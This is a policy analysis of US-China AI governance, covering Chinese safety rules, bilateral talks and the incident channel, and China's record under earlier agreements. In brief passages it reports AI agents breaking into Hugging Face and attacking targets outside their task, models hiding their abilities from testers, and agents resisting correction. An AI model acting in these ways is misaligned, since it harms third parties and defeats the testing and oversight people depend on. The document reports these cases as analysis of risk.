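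Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a beginning and that the aim was superintelligence. DeepSeek, which is now partly state-owned, is working on models that handle images and sound as well as text because it considers this ability a prerequisite for AGI. Graylin found that Chinese labs define AGI as being "smart enough to do human work" and count it as one long-term goal among several. A machine that could do all human work would also be AGI by most American definitions.

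China's shortage of chips makes the evidence hard to interpret. A country with a seventh of America's compute would have reason to emphasise applications, efficiency and openness even if its leaders badly wanted to reach AGI first. China's present strategy could therefore reflect either its leaders' preferences or an adaptation to the shortage, and it might change if chips became plentiful. The evidence indicates that the Chinese government has not publicly organised a national sprint to AGI, while several Chinese companies are trying to build it.

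This weakens one argument for the United States to rush, but it is less reassuring about the technology itself. The cases in Framework 3.0 suggest that a company trying only to build useful agents may still build one that can break into computers or resist correction.

### Whether "safety" means political control

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and officials have long used it for public order as well as accidents. China Media Project uses this to dispute the idea that Chinese and Western views of AI safety are converging. Its main example is the 2024 company pledge, which Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment had cited as a sign of agreement on catastrophic risk. Ten of the 17 signatories helped to draft the standard with the 2,000 test questions, so they may have had political questions in mind when they promised "red teaming". This political meaning of safety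 affects how models answer. When China Media Project asked three of them to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture, those from Zhipu and DeepSeek named none and praised the government's work instead.

The objection applies to the pledge and to most of the binding rules. It doesn't apply to Framework 3.0, which covers models that hide their abilities from testers, an engineering problem under any political system. In September 2026, AI Safety in China also reported that the AI regulator had flagged both loss of control and biological risks. Officials can want both to prevent an AI catastrophe and to censor chatbots, but so far censorship has received most of the inspectors, deadlines and penalties.

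### Enforcement and private plans

Published rules are a poor guide to what companies have to do in practice. Concordia AI's 2025 review of the field, quoted in *Local detours on a narrow path*, described Chinese enforcement as "campaign-style" and "selective and uneven". Regulators may ignore a practice for months, then suddenly punish it when leaders make it a priority. A guideline with Xi's backing can therefore matter much more than a binding rule that regulators aren't enforcing at the time.

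Published texts also omit what officials prefer to keep private, including most military plans and any private orders to companies. Officials' actions give some clues to their views. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* argues that because Beijing allowed the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, officials did not regard their open distribution as an unacceptable risk. But nobody in authority may have tested the models for dangerous capabilities, in which case the releases don't reflect an informed judgement about the risk.

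It would be better evidence if a regulator delayed a model because it had failed such a test. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages in September 2026, and Moonshot curbed the use of Kimi for cyberattacks in October, but it isn't clear whether officials were involved in either decision. Moonshot's curbs were also limited, since Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of the British attack tasks.

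## What China has agreed to in talks on AI

China has joined international statements that warn of catastrophic harm from AI, but none of them obliges it to delay or withhold a model. It has also agreed with the United States that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and that the two governments should set up a channel for serious AI incidents. These bilateral promises are more specific than the international statements, but neither government has published a way to verify them.

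### International declarations

At the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, China, the US, 26 other countries and the European Union adopted the Bletchley Declaration. They agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" through misuse or because people failed to control them, and promised to study the risks together. On the summit's second day, a smaller group of governments that didn't include China backed government testing of models before release. A Chinese expert later joined the panel that advises the *International AI Safety Report*.

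The two countries have often made different choices about later texts.

| Text | China | US | What signatories supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration (November 2023) | Signed | Signed | Joint study of frontier risks |
| Seoul ministerial statement (May 2024) | Did not sign | Signed | Work on thresholds for severe risks |
| Seoul blueprint on military AI (September 2024) | Did not sign | Signed | Responsible military use, including human control over nuclear weapons |
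| Paris summit statement (February 2025) | Signed | Did not sign | Open, inclusive and sustainable AI |
| Paris Call (November 2026) | Did not sign | Did not sign | Outside testing "where appropriate" and shared incident alerts |

China and the United States also supported two UN General Assembly resolutions in 2024, an American one on safe and trustworthy AI and a Chinese one on helping poorer countries build AI capacity. Neither is binding or covers military AI.

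A government that refuses to sign a text may still accept parts of it. China rejected the Seoul blueprint on military AI, but two months later Xi Jinping accepted human control over nuclear weapons in a meeting with President Biden. China's absence from the Paris Call is also hard to interpret, because few governments joined. The Next Web reported that only six countries and ten companies signed it. China's absence does show that Beijing, despite calling for cooperation, doesn't join every initiative, even one that promises the kind of incident alerts it has discussed with Washington.

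### China's proposals for world governance

Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. He called for human control of AI and risk-based testing, but also opposed exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development. Beijing makes the same complaint about American chip controls.

Premier Li Qiang presented a fuller Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai in July 2025, three days after the Trump administration published a plan for winning the AI race. Most of the Chinese plan's 13 points are about spreading the benefits of AI, for instance through data centres, open-source models and training for developing countries. The point on safety calls for risk assessments, testing systems, shared information about threats and emergency response, but the plan sets no limits on model capabilities.

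Li also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly based in Shanghai, and Xi promoted the idea to Asian and Pacific leaders that November. China wants the United Nations to be the main venue for AI governance, with developing countries fully involved. These countries have good reason to want a say, because they would suffer from a catastrophe they did nothing to cause. But a body without the US could not limit the most capable developers. China's wish to spread open models could also conflict with its calls for safety.

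### Geneva and Lima

Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 that their governments should talk about AI. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024 but issued no joint statement. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results of the talks "modest".

One problem was that Washington sent technical experts led by White House and State Department officials, while Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* adds that several Chinese technology agencies took part in supporting roles. In its view, China treated the talks mainly as a way to stabilise relations, much like earlier talks on climate, whereas the US wanted a specialised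 channel for managing risk. Beijing could therefore be satisfied with a meeting that disappointed Washington.

In November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society, writing before the autumn 2026 summits, called this the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. Neither country gave up much by agreeing, since neither had said it wanted a machine to make that decision.

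The Lima statement does not cover AI that warns or advises leaders, and Beijing may prefer that. A commentary from Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy argues that a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications is unrealistic, and that both governments should consider the benefits as well as the risks. It recommends finding red lines both could accept.

The Geneva talks never had a second round, because the channel ended with the change of US administration in January 2025. More than two years passed before officials held another dialogue on AI.

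### From Beijing to Washington in 2026

After Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China's foreign ministry announced that the leaders had agreed to a government dialogue on AI (Zhu 2026, *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table*). The leaders signed nothing on AI, according to Stan (2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*).

That summer's breaches by American and Chinese models during tests gave both governments more reason to talk. But the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026) advised keeping expectations low, because the two governments had different priorities and earlier talks had mostly been frustrating.

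US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September. Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. China's commerce ministry counted the discussion as the first round of the AI dialogue and placed it under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

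This arrangement has an advantage over Geneva because Bessent and He are senior enough to make commitments that their leaders will support. But neither is a specialist in AI safety, and a tariff dispute could now interrupt talks about loss of control. Either government could also offer cooperation on safety in exchange for a trade concession, which would make that cooperation depend on the trade deal.

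Xi arrived in Washington three days later for a state visit, and the two leaders approved the dialogue and the channel. Their governments described the result in similar terms, but with some differences:

- The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announces a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents". It adds that both sides agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".
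- Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) announces a dialogue on "artificial intelligence" and a channel for "AI-related incidents". It doesn't mention any agreement to change the name.

Both texts cover risks and benefits and include a promise of another exchange in or by November. The difference in name could matter in a crisis. Trump uses "super intelligence" as a new term for AI in general, but most researchers use it to mean AI far beyond human ability. An official who took the term in the researchers' sense could argue that an accident with an ordinary AI agent wasn't an "SI incident" and didn't require an alert.

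### Shenzhen and the "minimum guardrails"

In October, both governments were discussing AI cooperation as a possible result of the leaders' next meeting, according to The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026). Bessent described the American agenda in a speech on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of them.

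Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes one version of the agreement in which people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and another in which no "major military operation" should begin without a person.

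The first version would cover a drone choosing which truck to attack, but the second might not if a person had ordered the wider operation. Bessent also didn't define "involved". An officer who approves each strike is involved, but so is one who starts a system in the morning and could in theory switch it off. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported on 28 November that neither government had explained how the agreement would work.

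China's published account is more general. According to Xinhua's report, carried in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi called for closer coordination against AI's security risks and said AI must always remain under human control. The report does not mention military decisions. The leaders may still have agreed on them, since such summaries omit much of what is discussed, but the evidence for the agreement comes from only one side.

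The claim that the US and China agreed on "minimum guardrails" has weaker support. The phrase appears in BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), which doesn't list the guardrails. It doesn't appear in Xinhua's report or in the remarks by Bessent that AsiaOne quotes. Until one of the governments publishes such a commitment, the phrase is best treated as a journalist's description of the talks.

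It is also unclear whether the second round of the dialogue took place. On 8 October a reporter asked Mao Ning, a spokeswoman for China's foreign ministry, when the round would be held and whether senior officials would attend, and she referred the question to the department in charge. On 24 November, in an article for the Chinese outlet Caixin, Gilad Abiri still described the round as planned for that month. Neither government appears to have announced that it took place. Officials may have held it privately or counted the discussion in Shenzhen, which Bessent had said would advance the dialogue, as the second round.

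Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit of large economies in Miami. Trade will probably take up much of the meeting, because the leaders still have to settle tariff cuts and their trade truce expires on 10 January. A broad AI agreement among all G20 members is unlikely, because the US, as host, has asked the group not to govern the technology.

### What the incident channel would need

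In July 2026 about 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open AI models. Suppose similar agents had broken into a Chinese power company. China's security services would see an intrusion from American computers and might mistake it for the start of an attack, especially during a crisis over Taiwan. With a quick message, Washington could explain that the agents were out of control and help Chinese engineers stop them.

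For that message to arrive in time, OpenAI would have to notice the problem and tell the US government. American officials would have to decide it was serious enough to report, and reach a Chinese official who was on duty and had the authority to act. That official would need to contact the power company and anyone preparing a response. The Americans would also have to provide technical details, such as which computers the agents were using and how to block them.

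Few details of the alert channel are public. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the governments hadn't explained who would staff the channel, which incidents would warrant an alert, or what should happen after one.

| What the channel needs | What is public |
|---|---|
| A threshold for reporting | Bessent refers to "serious" incidents, without a definition |
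| Contacts who are always available | No names or offices |
| A deadline and a list of details to share | Bessent expects swift notice, but has given no deadline or list |
| Duties after an alert | None |
| A duty on companies to inform their own government | None in the published terms |

As in any alert system, the threshold is difficult to choose. Suppose, for illustration, that developers record 1,000 incidents a year, five of which could look like an attack by the other country. A threshold low enough to catch all five might also let through 200 harmless ones. Officials would then receive about four alerts a week, of which only one in 41 mattered, and might stop reading them carefully. A high threshold would avoid overloading officials but could miss an incident that seemed minor at first.

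Chinese negotiators have apparently considered these details. Yuyuan Tantian, a Chinese state-media account, wrote that people involved in the talks had run short of time in September and planned to discuss specifics in November. Its article, carried by Wallstreetcn as *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, says the governments should agree on how to grade risks, including which behaviour counts as a severe loss of control. It says they should also settle which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens to a side that doesn't comply, and should bring more countries into the discussion.

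Consequences for not reporting would make the channel much stronger than the one Bessent described, though the article isn't an official proposal. They would also be hard to apply, because a government can penalise a failure to report only if it learns about the incident some other way.

Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, argues in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) that the channel doesn't require trust, only that both countries accept they are vulnerable. This is convincing for an accident that threatens the country reporting it, which would want help. It is less convincing when a country thinks it is safer to stay silent, since an alert could reveal what an unreleased model can do, embarrass a leading company or expose the government to demands for compensation. The country receiving the alert might also suspect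 that the other had attacked deliberately and was calling it an accident.

Even with a hotline, one side may not answer. Lim and Kok recall that after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake in 1999, US officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts. Regular exercises would test whether the contacts respond and show each side how the other interprets an ambiguous message.

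Even a reliable channel would miss many incidents with open-weight models. Bessent described the channel as a way for each government to report incidents involving its own models, but if a criminal in a third country used a downloaded copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro to attack an American bank, nobody in China would necessarily know. The channel is also used only after something has gone wrong, so Abiri suggests that the governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system.

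### What each side suspects

In public, Xi sounds more favourable to joint rules than Trump. In Washington, Xi said the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI under human control. Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails and had told reporters earlier that month that "whoever wins with AI wins", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026).

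*US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, set a limit on the new dialogue almost immediately. He wrote that it must not "drift toward global governance" and that the US rejected any "globalist scheme of control". This conflicts with China's wish to bring more countries into the discussion. The two governments can exchange alerts without resolving that conflict, but they would have to resolve it to build the kind of world body that China proposes.

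Each side has reasons to doubt the other's motives. Many in Beijing suspect that American concern about safety is partly a way to contain China. George Chen of the Asia Group, a consultancy, told Lim and Kok that China sees America's "zero sum" approach as the main problem, because Washington hopes to widen its lead. American officials have stated this aim. Bessent called the lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models in the interview where he described the military agreement. His government had tightened its chip controls that week.

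The US suspects that rules would slow it down and let China catch up. A limit on the most capable models would restrict American companies more, since they make most of those models. If China signed it and secretly kept developing such models, the US would be worse off than with no limit. China's record in the AI talks doesn't establish whether it would cheat, because it hasn't yet accepted a limit that would require it to give anything up. Xi's calls for human control don't prove that he would accept such a limit either, since he gives up little by making them while Washington is refusing to negotiate rules.

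These suspicions help explain what the governments have agreed to so far. Talks, incident alerts and human control over nuclear weapons don't change who is ahead in AI, so each side can accept them even if it doubts the other's motives. Neither government has agreed to a shared limit on training or release, which could change who is ahead.

The two countries could still cooperate on more than alerts without agreeing to limits. AI Safety in China quotes a Chinese expert who considers a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic and prefers narrow projects, such as technical exchanges on safety tests and joint or parallel exercises for AI emergencies. Kyle Chan of Brookings similarly told EconoTimes that the countries might begin by sharing technical information that isn't sensitive. A method for detecting whether a model is hiding its abilities could help both countries' testers without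 making either country's models more capable. A test that measures exactly how well a model can attack a computer network would be harder to share, since each government might use it to improve its own attacks.

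## How China has behaved under earlier agreements on dangerous technologies

China hasn't yet accepted a limit on AI that would require it to give anything up, so the best evidence of how it would behave under one is its record with agreements on other dangerous technologies. Analysts have argued from that record that China can't be trusted to keep its agreements and that, regardless of which agreements it has signed, its political system makes accidents more likely and more harmful.

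The best-known version of the claim about accidents appears in *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). CNAS sees an "outsized likelihood" that AI catastrophes will originate in China. It gives three reasons: the Communist Party is pushing to develop AI quickly, has managed past crises badly, and censors information about accidents. *Foreign Affairs* published an earlier form of the argument in 2023, which held that Beijing's haste had already invited disaster in other fields.

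The worst example is the Great Leap Forward of 1958–62. The party set extreme targets for steel and grain, local officials reported harvests that didn't exist, and the state took grain based on those reports. Tens of millions of people starved. All three of CNAS's factors were present, but China was then far poorer and more isolated than it is now, so more recent cases are a better test.

### The return of a banned gas

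Manufacturers once used the gas CFC-11 to make foam insulation. Because it destroys ozone, which shields people from ultraviolet light, countries agreed to phase it out under the Montreal Protocol of 1987. China joined in 1991 and had until 2010 to stop making it. *China's enforcement of international environmental agreements* (Yang, 2024) notes that China received the largest share of the fund that richer countries set up to help pay for the phase-out. China reported that it had met the deadline.

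In May 2018, scientists from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) and European universities reported that the amount of CFC-11 in the air had been falling only about half as fast since 2013 as before. They calculated that yearly emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, give or take 5,000, although countries had reported almost no production since 2006.

*Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) estimated how much CFC-11 each area was releasing, which global averages couldn't show. It used readings from two stations downwind of China, one in South Korea and one in Japan. The readings rose when the wind had passed over a source, so the study combined them with models of the winds to work out where the gas came from.

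Rigby and colleagues found that eastern China emitted 7,000 tonnes a year more CFC-11 in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, with a standard deviation of 3,000 tonnes. The true increase was probably between about 1,000 and 13,000 tonnes, so it is fairly certain that emissions rose, but unclear by how much. They attributed at least 40–60% of the global rise to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Too few monitoring stations covered the rest of Asia, Africa and South America to trace the remainder.

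The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, bought chemicals from Chinese suppliers, found CFC-11 in them and accused 18 companies. According to Yang, EIA thought stricter building standards and the phase-out of a legal substitute had pushed up the substitute's price, so small foam makers secretly went back to the banned CFC-11.

China's delegation denounced EIA's "baseless accusations" at a treaty meeting in July 2018. The Government of China's *Report of China on progress made in the monitoring and management system* (2019) states that officials demolished two hidden CFC-11 factories that same month. They then inspected 1,172 companies, and in November China admitted to the other parties that its monitoring was "extremely weak". It gave inspectors portable detectors, sent supervisors to all 16 plants that produced the main raw material for CFC-11 as a by-product, and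 publicised rewards of up to 500,000 yuan for informants. In 2020 a court sentenced the head of one company to ten months in prison, China Daily reported.

CFC-11 emissions fell quickly. *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2021) estimates the global drop in that one year at 18,000 ± 6,000 tonnes. According to NOAA's *Discovery in 2018 posed first real test of the Montreal Protocol*, eastern China's emissions in 2019 were 10,000 tonnes below their 2014–2017 level and back to their pre-2013 level.

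Montzka and colleagues think the drop probably came from enforcement in China and elsewhere, but the evidence is incomplete. Chinese officials reported only about 43 tonnes of finished CFC-11 at the three factories they had raided by mid-2019, a tiny fraction of what the air measurements implied, so most producers must have escaped or shut down quietly. Measurements of related gases suggest that production in eastern China was already falling in 2017–2018, so part of the decline may have begun before the scandal. *Banked CFC-11 contributes to an unforeseen emission rise* (2025) argues that leaks from old products also contributed to the rise. Those leaks can't explain the hidden factories, though, and are unlikely to explain such a sudden fall.

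No public evidence shows that Beijing ordered or knew about the illegal production before 2018. The case looks more like a failure to control small companies than deliberate cheating by the state. Chinese regulators relied on quotas and registration, and Yang explains that they had no procedures for finding CFC-11 in foam chemicals because they didn't expect anyone to use it again. Foreign scientists detected the violation, which could otherwise have gone on for years.

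A similar dispute is still unresolved over HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that forms when factories make a common refrigerant. Stanley, Say and colleagues (2020) calculated in *Increase in global emissions of HFC-23 despite near-total expected reductions* that Chinese and Indian programmes should have cut global emissions by 87% between 2014 and 2017, but emissions rose. A later amendment to the Montreal Protocol required countries to destroy the gas as far as practicable.

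*Report of the Scientific Assessment Panel in response to Decision XXXVI/3* (Montzka, Burkholder and colleagues, 2025) estimated that eastern China emitted 5,600 tonnes in 2023, give or take 700. China had reported 900 tonnes for the whole country. North-western Europe also emitted several times what its governments had reported, though the amount was only about 150 tonnes. The data show that China's reports are badly wrong. But nobody has comparable air measurements for the United States, India or Russia since 2019, so we can't tell whether China is less honest or less careful than those countries.

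China has since built some monitoring of its own. *Sustained Decline in CFC-12 Emissions from China* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used measurements from three Chinese stations to show that emissions of CFC-12, another banned gas, fell by 72% between 2016 and 2024.

### Nuclear weapons

China tested its first nuclear bomb in 1964 but joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty only in 1992. The treaty lets China keep its weapons, as one of five recognised nuclear states. In return, China promised not to help other countries get nuclear weapons and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

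China soon strained the first promise when a Chinese state company sold Pakistan about 5,000 ring magnets in 1995 for machines that enrich uranium. American intelligence discovered the sale, and in May 1996 China pledged not to assist nuclear facilities outside international inspection.

China signed the treaty banning nuclear tests in September 1996, after conducting 45 tests, according to the encyclopedia article *China and weapons of mass destruction*. China and the United States have never ratified the treaty, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, so the ban is not in force. In February 2026 a US official accused China of a secret test in June 2020. China denied it, and the treaty's monitoring organisation said it had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test explosion at that time. Its sensors can miss very small explosions, so this doesn't rule out a test.

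China now has about 600 nuclear warheads, according to *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026). *China’s nuclear stockpile growing as disarmament era ends* (Choi, 2026) reports a Swedish institute's estimate of 620. The arsenal has more than doubled since 2019, and the Pentagon expects it to exceed 1,000 warheads by 2030. But *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities* (Schneider, 2026) quotes the Pentagon as finding that production had slowed by 2024, while warning that the Pentagon's past estimates were often too low.

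Beijing didn't announce the expansion of its nuclear arsenal. American researchers revealed much of it in 2021, when they found more than 200 new missile silos in commercial satellite images. Even inside China, many senior officials and experts don't know the government's nuclear strategy, according to Semafor's summary of work by the nuclear scholar Tong Zhao.

No treaty limits the number of Chinese warheads, but the growth is hard to reconcile with China's promise to work towards disarmament. *Chinese nuclear weapons 2025* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) described China as the only party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty that was significantly increasing its arsenal. The US and Russia are still far ahead, with 5,177 and 5,459 warheads respectively (Breaking Defense, 2025), and their last treaty limiting those weapons expired in February 2026.

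Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, argues from Chinese sources that since the 1960s the size of China's nuclear force has depended on how its leaders see their main adversary. On this view, China would build less if it felt safer, and it isn't rushing to match the US. Secrecy makes the theory hard to test. There is clearer evidence that Beijing avoids limits that would lock it into an inferior position. It has refused to join American and Russian arms reductions while its arsenal is so much smaller than theirs, and it could object to a cap on AI for the same reason while it has a fraction of America's compute.

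### Epidemics in 2003 and 2019–2020

SARS, which killed almost 800 people worldwide, appeared in Guangdong Province in November 2002. China told the World Health Organization about the outbreak the following February. The delay broke no treaty, because the international rules at the time required countries to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever. But officials then hid the spread of SARS in Beijing. In April a military doctor, Jiang Yanyong, told journalists that hospitals had many more patients than the health minister admitted. Within weeks the government sacked the minister and the city's mayor, and Beijing's official count rose from 37 cases to 339.

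China afterwards built an online system that let hospitals report infections directly to national authorities. In 2005, WHO's members, including China, agreed on stronger rules that require a government to notify WHO within 24 hours of concluding that an outbreak may be an international emergency.

Covid-19 tested those reforms. Doctors in Wuhan noticed an unusual pneumonia in December 2019. WHO learned of it on 31 December from a notice on the city's website and from a disease-alert service, and asked China for details. China replied on 3 January, the same day that police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned his colleagues. A Shanghai laboratory published the virus's genome on 11 January without official permission, and the authorities closed the laboratory the next day for "rectification". Chinese officials did not confirm that the virus was spreading between people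 until 20 January. They locked down Wuhan three days later.

If infections doubled every three and a half days early in an epidemic, a two-week delay would mean 16 times as many infections when controls began. The online system couldn't prevent this delay because local officials and national authorities still controlled what doctors and laboratories could say. China has also withheld data on early cases that WHO requested for its work on the virus's origin, which remains unresolved.

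These two epidemics are the strongest support for CNAS's argument about censorship and crisis management. They also show that China can act very fast once its leaders decide to. Other governments wasted some of the warning they did receive. In 2021 an independent panel set up by WHO criticised China's response in January 2020, but also called February a lost month in which many countries waited to see what would happen.

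China revised its infectious disease law in 2025 to encourage early reports and protect people whose reports turn out to be mistaken. No outbreak has yet shown whether local officials will follow the new rules.

### The gene-edited babies

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had altered as embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV. No treaty forbade this, but Chinese guidelines from 2003 did, without setting a criminal penalty. In 2015 the Chinese Academy of Sciences had co-hosted an international summit whose organisers said it would be irresponsible to create such babies until scientists had resolved the safety problems and society broadly agreed to it.

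A reporter for *MIT Technology Review* exposed the project after finding documents in a Chinese registry of clinical trials. State media praised the work and then deleted the praise, and more than 100 Chinese scientists condemned the experiment. In December 2019 a court sentenced He to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan. In 2021 China made implanting gene-edited human embryos a crime punishable by up to seven years in prison.

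He had forged an ethics approval, so Chinese regulators were deceived, though they also supervised him poorly. His wish to be first fits CNAS's point about haste, but personal ambition explains it at least as well as pressure from the state. Several American scientists also knew of his plans and didn't alert the authorities. After the story became public, China punished him and passed a clear law within about two years. As with CFC-11, rules existed but nobody was checking that they were followed.

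### Soviet and American failures

The Soviet Union committed a far worse breach than any of these. It signed the 1972 convention banning biological weapons and then secretly expanded its programme to employ tens of thousands of people. The United States finished destroying its chemical weapons 11 years after its 2012 deadline, but it did so openly and under international inspection. It has also lawfully left agreements such as the Iran nuclear deal, which gives other countries a different reason to doubt its promises.

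Accidents allow a closer comparison.

| Accident | Who exposed it | Delay before the government told the public |
|---|---|---|
| Anthrax leak in Sverdlovsk, Soviet Union, 1979 | Émigrés and US intelligence | 13 years |
| Chernobyl nuclear disaster, Soviet Union, 1986 | Workers at a Swedish power station, who detected fallout | Under three days |
| Spread of SARS in Beijing, 2003 | A Chinese military doctor | About seven weeks |
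| Live anthrax shipments by a US Army laboratory, found in 2015 | A private American laboratory | Five days after that laboratory's report |

The American case was just as careless as the others, since the Army had been sending out badly sterilised samples for over a decade. The difference was that a private company could report the problem without fear, and the Pentagon then admitted it. This supports the claim that closed political systems make accidents worse by hiding them. It is much weaker evidence that such systems have more accidents.

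Published accident counts don't reliably show which country is safer, because countries disclose different shares of their accidents. Suppose one country has 100 laboratory accidents and discloses 90%, while another has 300 and discloses 20%. The published totals would be 90 and 60, so the more dangerous country would look safer. The same problem affects comparisons of AI incidents, since American companies publish more about their failures than Chinese companies do.

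### How far the record carries over to AI

People remember these few cases because something went wrong. They may make China's record look worse than it is, because compliance attracts little attention, or better than it is, because some breaches may never have been discovered. On the available evidence, Beijing has usually acted against violations by companies and individuals after outsiders exposed them, but its own reports have been unreliable, and it has kept secrets most firmly where its security or reputation was at stake. The claim that China cannot be trusted is therefore too broad.

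Many competing companies would have to obey a limit on advanced AI, as foam makers had to obey the ban on CFC-11. But China gave up very little by enforcing that ban, because legal substitutes existed and the foam industry had no strategic importance. China's leaders consider advanced AI vital, so the nuclear case is a better guide to how hard they would bargain over a limit and how much they would hide.

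Violations of an AI agreement would also be harder to detect. Scientists in South Korea and Japan could measure Chinese emissions without China's permission because the wind carried the gas to them, but software leaves no such trace. Outsiders can test an open-weight model after its release, but a company could train a forbidden model and use it only internally. Inspectors would need other evidence, such as the chips and electricity the company uses.

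The ozone case also moved slowly. The first publication came about five years after emissions rose, and emissions took another year to fall. The ozone layer could tolerate that delay, but a similar one might make an AI limit ineffective, since a company could train several generations of models in five years.

An AI agreement would depend more on insiders who report violations, because so little can be measured from outside. China offered rewards to anyone who exposed illegal CFC-11, but police reprimanded Li for privately warning about a disease. Engineers at a Chinese AI company would need to know in advance that the law protected them, even if their report embarrassed an important company or the government.

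## The strategies analysts propose

Analysts who agree on most of the facts about China recommend very different strategies. Some want the United States to stay ahead and use its lead to develop AI more carefully. Others would rely on the ability of the United States and China to sabotage each other's most dangerous projects. Treaty advocates want both countries to accept limits that inspectors can check, and some critics deny that the two have to race.

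### Keep a lead and spend it on safety

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on AI companies to slow down. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had attacked targets unrelated to their task. Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

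His plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, as some banks already do for their regulators. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of development, with help from governments because some of this coordination is legally difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately.

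Amodei doesn't want American companies to give up their lead. Bauschard (2026) reports in *The Race to What?* that Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead of projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. If American companies would reach a dangerous level of AI in 12 months and Chinese companies six months later, the Americans could stop for six months or work at two-thirds of their normal speed for 18 months, but either way they would gain only six months.

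Amodei thinks "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, but the best estimate of Kimi K3's lag in July was four to six months. Chip controls might lengthen the American lead. An American slowdown might also slow China, since Chinese developers would have fewer new American models to learn from, but nobody knows by how much.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, considers even two years far too short. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, and that the United States can't make AI safe enough by relying on its lead alone.

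In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei suggested a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much stronger new model to improve future ones. Using the AI Futures Project's model, Lifland estimated that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. These medians are uncertain, but the longer delay is about as long as the American lead over K3. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day version, which would delay the two milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively.

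OpenAI's leaders stated a different condition for slowing down. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, wrote on 6 September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer" (Curi, Mills and Fried, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). According to Mowshowitz (*An Alien Mind*, 2026), Pachocki said that OpenAI would hold back further scaling on its own if necessary but couldn't solve the problem alone. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Fortune that the company shouldn't train or deploy a model without a credible case that people could control it (*Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns*, 2026).

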